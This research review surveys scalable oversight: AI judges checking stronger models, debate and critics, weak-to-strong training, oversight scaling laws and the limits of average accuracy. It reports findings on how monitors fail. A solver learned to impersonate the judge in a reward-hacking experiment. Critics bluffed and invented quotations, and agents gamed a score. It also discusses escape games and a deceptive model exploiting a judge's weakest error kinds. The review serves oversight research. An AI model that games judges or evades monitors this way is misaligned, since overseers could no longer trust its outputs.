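In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 14 open models and GPT-4o solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and ordinary-language reasoning from 12 benchmarks, and judge one another's solutions. Each model wrote 64 solutions per problem. The judges saw samples of these, balanced between right and wrong where possible, and had no answer key.

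Judges accepted a larger share of right answers on easy problems than on hard ones, but the share of wrong answers they accepted showed no consistent trend with difficulty. One likely reason is that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. Their own solutions are more often wrong on hard problems, which leads them to reject right answers.

The generator's strength mainly affected how often the judge accepted wrong answers. For a fair comparison, Zhou and colleagues kept only problems that every generator had gotten wrong at least once. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32 percent of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but 83 percent of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. In the cases they examined, weak models' wrong solutions contradicted themselves, while strong models carried an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument. Even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted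 every right answer, its approval would raise the odds that an answer was right by a factor of only 1.2 for Qwen3-32B, compared with 3.1 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Models that solved more problems were generally better judges. On medium problems, judging improved steadily with solving ability, but on hard mathematics problems, the average of the judges' accuracy on right answers and their accuracy on wrong answers levelled off at about 65 percent. When the generator was strong, using GPT-4o as the judge instead of the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B added little.

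Zhou and colleagues conclude that better judges alone cannot solve the problem. Their evidence goes only as far as GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and they acknowledge that a substantially stronger judge might catch more errors. But that would help little in overseeing the strongest model, because no stronger model exists to judge it.

In a worked example, a judge accepts 90 percent of right answers from both a weaker and a stronger generator, but catches a smaller share of the stronger one's errors.

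| | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 60% | 90% |
| False acceptance rate | 20% | 60% |
| Share wrong without the judge | 40% | 10% |
| Share wrong among accepted answers | 12.9% | 6.9% |
| Reduction due to the judge | 3.1 times | 1.45 times |

Users get fewer errors from the stronger model because it makes fewer, even though the judge catches a smaller share of them. Per 1,000 answers, the judge catches 320 of the weaker model's 400 errors and only 40 of the stronger model's 100. If the judge had still accepted only 20 percent of wrong answers, as it did with the weaker model, only 2.4 percent of the stronger model's accepted answers would be wrong. If it accepted 90 percent of wrong answers, its verdicts would not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

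### When a critic helps

In many early debate experiments, the judge could not see the text a question was about, so debaters could help just by quoting it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a harder case, in which the judge sees both the problem and the proposed answer. A strong model proposes an answer and argues for it, and a critic using the same model agrees or disagrees. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge hears only the proposer.

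The experiments covered five pairs of models on programming problems or grid puzzles. Debate helped in three pairs, including Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as the judge. In those pairs, it lowered the false acceptance rate by 7.3 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy, while the judge rejected about the same share of right answers. A single critique produced nearly all of the gain, and further rebuttals added nothing.

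In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also tended to summarize the critic's objections instead of checking them. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had checked the answer itself 67 to 82 percent of the time, depending on the format. With a critic, this fell to between 16 and 31 percent.

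All the debaters were more accurate at judging than at solving, so this gap did not predict where debate would help. The evidence that the critic's advantage is the deciding factor is weak because it comes from only five pairs.

Elasky and colleagues mainly report macro-F1, which averages a score for right answers and a score for wrong ones. They concede, in the discussion under *When does debate help a weak judge?*, that this measure can change just because a judge becomes more or less willing to accept answers. The separate error rates are better evidence that debate helped, because the judge accepted wrong answers less often without a matching rise in how often it rejected right ones.

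*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared people with AI judges on unfamiliar topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules). One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another argued for a false one. About half the people started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. After they heard a single adviser, who might argue for either statement, their accuracy was about 50 percent.

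Among AI judges without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, which could be chance. Debate moved human judges towards the truth, which is encouraging, but 57.6 percent is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

### Training with an opponent

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic can protect a judge from reward hacking while a generator trains on the judge's verdicts. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticize solutions. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

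Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. By 60 percent of the way through training, almost all its solutions contained them. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer.

Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent with the critic, 72.6 percent without it and 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The critic raised the peak only slightly, but it matters more that accuracy stayed near the peak, since developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

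The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by making it answer briefly and without reasoning first, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. A rebuttal from the solver helped this weakened judge, though it had not helped the ordinary one.

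In a separate test, the researchers used true labels to reward the critic for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model learned to classify solutions accurately when they trained it to. A critic that can tell whether a solution is correct may therefore still fail to convince a weak judge.

These schemes remain experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such scalable oversight methods in production.

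### Learning from a weaker teacher

In weak-to-strong training, the judge's labels teach the stronger model directly. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured success as the share of the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student trained on weak labels} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{student trained on true labels} - \text{weak teacher}}.$$

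"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" (Burns et al., 2023) reports that GPT-4, when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks between that model's performance and its own when trained on correct labels. This rose to nearly 80 percent when training also reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers. But models trained on a weaker model's labels usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap at predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer. That task is closer to what oversight requires, so the success on language tasks may be misleading.

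More recently, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, tried to remove the teacher's bad labels. They trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activity whether a label was right, and kept the labels it rated most likely to be right. In one test on general knowledge, the teacher, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 52.6 percent, and the student, Qwen3-14B, scored 79.4 percent before training. After training, the student scored 86.0 percent with randomly chosen teacher labels, 87.1 percent with the selected labels and 87.0 percent with true labels.

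The filtered labels thus worked as well as true labels, although unfiltered labels had already produced most of the improvement. The network also needs true labels from a related task. It became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles, so it is least dependable on the new kinds of work for which an overseer would most need it.

AI systems can also search for better training methods. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people recovered 23 percent of the gap between small Qwen models in seven days, and a team of Claude agents then recovered 97 percent. The agents could work towards a measured score, and Anthropic reports that they gamed it in ways the researchers had not anticipated. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results did not hold in production. A method that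 recovers the gap on a task with known answers may not do so elsewhere.

### Scaling laws for oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how oversight changes as models improve by treating it as a game between a guard and an opponent who tries to evade it. Each model gets one Elo rating as a guard, $E_G$, and another as an opponent, $E_H$. Elo ratings come from chess, and the guard's chance of winning is

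$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

An opponent rated 400 points above the guard is a ten-to-one favourite. In four games, Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with a rating of each model's general ability. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In debate, the judge is the guard and the debaters are the opponents. The third game involves finding malicious code in a program, and the fourth involves stopping an AI system from escaping in a simulated story.

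General ability helped guards more than opponents in every game except the one with malicious code. In that game, more capable models were more likely to write malicious code that worked, but they were no better at hiding it.

The researchers then considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Ten steps that each succeed 99 percent of the time have a 90 percent chance of all succeeding. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, divided into the number of steps that works best, the fitted curves predict success rates of 51.7 percent for debate, 13.5 percent for Mafia, 10.0 percent for malicious code and 9.4 percent for the simulated escape. The debate figure is barely above the 50 percent expected from a judge who picks a side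 at random.

By comparison, Engels and colleagues cite a US requirement that aircraft have fewer than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours. The units differ, so the comparison shows only how far oversight falls short of the standards for other dangerous technologies. The predictions for chains are uncertain because they extrapolate from simple games in which the models were only acting as opponents. They are also calculated by multiplying the probabilities for each step as if failures were independent, although models in a chain may share blind spots.

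### Models that make the same mistakes

Jin and colleagues found that models are especially likely to accept their own errors. Using a different model as the judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' answers are after allowing for their accuracy:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

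Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models give the same answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give to each option. For example, two independent models that are each right on 90 percent of ten-option questions would agree about 81 percent of the time. If they actually agree 90 percent of the time, $\kappa$ is 0.47.

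Nine judges then marked written answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine tended to give higher marks to models more like themselves (average correlation 0.84). After controlling for the models' accuracy, the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right but only 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though Llama had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51 percent to 41 percent.

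Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. These findings are correlations, so they don't prove that similarity causes the higher marks. The trend comes from models released by early 2025. If it has continued, developers will have more trouble finding a capable judge whose mistakes differ from those of the model it checks. Similarity may also limit weak-to-strong training, since student models gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed from the teacher's.

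Agreement between similar models is weak evidence because a second judge helps only if it catches errors the first one missed. Suppose a generator is right 90 percent of the time, and a judge accepts 90 percent of its right answers and 20 percent of its wrong ones. About 2.4 percent of the accepted answers are wrong. Requiring approval from a second, independent judge with the same rates would cut this to 0.5 percent. But if the second judge accepts 80 percent of the wrong answers the first accepted, the figure falls only to 2.1 percent.

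Discussion between similar judges may not help either. Carro and colleagues assembled panels of seven AI judges and told some to hold a true belief and the others a false one. In panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 percent of the time and corrected a wrong one 8.6 percent of the time. In panels of different models, these rates were 11.1 and 27.8 percent. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent in the panels of different models but did not improve it in the panels of copies.

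### Why average accuracy is not enough

A judge's false acceptance rate is an average over different kinds of error:

$$f = \sum_k w_k f_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the share of errors that are of kind $k$, and $f_k$ is how often the judge accepts them. Rare errors barely affect this average, however serious they are. Suppose one in 1,000 faulty programs contains a deliberate security hole, and a judge accepts all of these but only 5 percent of the other faulty programs. Its false acceptance rate is 5.1 percent. A judge that catches every security hole and is otherwise identical has a rate of 5.0 percent, so a test on random errors would hardly tell them apart.

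Testing a judge separately on serious errors takes many examples. To be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 percent of them, researchers would need to see it catch about 300 without missing any. If such errors occur in one output in 10,000, finding 300 by random sampling would take about three million outputs. Someone would also have to recognise the errors without relying on the judge.

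A model that deliberately misleads the judge can choose which kinds of error to make. The judge's reliability then depends on the highest $f_k$ the model can find, since the model can make that kind of error repeatedly. A judge with an excellent average can therefore still miss every deliberate error.

Leike argues that getting judges to use their full ability would also help against deception. If detecting bad behaviour is easier than producing it, such a judge should catch bad behaviour by a model of similar size. This is plausible for models of equal ability, but it depends on detection being easier, and a much stronger model could still deceive the judge.

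Some theoretical work on debate addresses the worst case. Elasky and colleagues describe "doubly-efficient" debate, in which an honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation and a dishonest one gains nothing from exponentially more. A later version aims to handle persuasive arguments that are too complicated for the judge to evaluate. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that these formal results hold under particular conditions. They don't establish that trained language models will argue as the theory requires, and the critics in Kenton and colleagues' experiment learned to bluff.

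Experiments have so far used fairly mild forms of deception. When Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers, it sometimes revealed this by writing, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Further training taught the solver to ignore the instruction. Engels and colleagues say the malicious code in their game was often obvious to people. An oversight method that passes such tests might still fail against a capable model that is trying to mislead its judge.

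### What an overseer would have to measure

To rely on a scheme for serious errors, an overseer would need to know:

- **Error rates on the current model.** The overseer should measure true and false acceptance on the model's own outputs, separately for each kind of serious error, and repeat this whenever the model changes.
- **Performance on hidden flaws.** Leike suggests inserting flaws into real outputs, and training models to make these flaws as subtle and severe as possible. The test should report the worst results as well as the average, and how they change as the attacker tries harder.
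- **What the critic adds.** This includes the share of known flaws it reports, the share of its objections that are false, and the judge's error rates with and without its help.
- **Shared mistakes.** If there are several judges, the overseer needs to know how often one accepts the wrong answers that another has accepted.
- **The effect of the ability gap.** Testing judges against models that are slightly, moderately and much stronger would show how quickly oversight gets worse.
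- **Expected failures in use.** If a model produces ten million outputs, one in 10,000 has a serious flaw, and the judge misses 1 percent of those, about ten will get through.

Leike warns that the choice of inserted flaws matters a great deal and that realistic flaws are hard to make. A larger test cannot fully solve this problem, because it can include only flaws that the testers or their models could devise, and a stronger model may find others.
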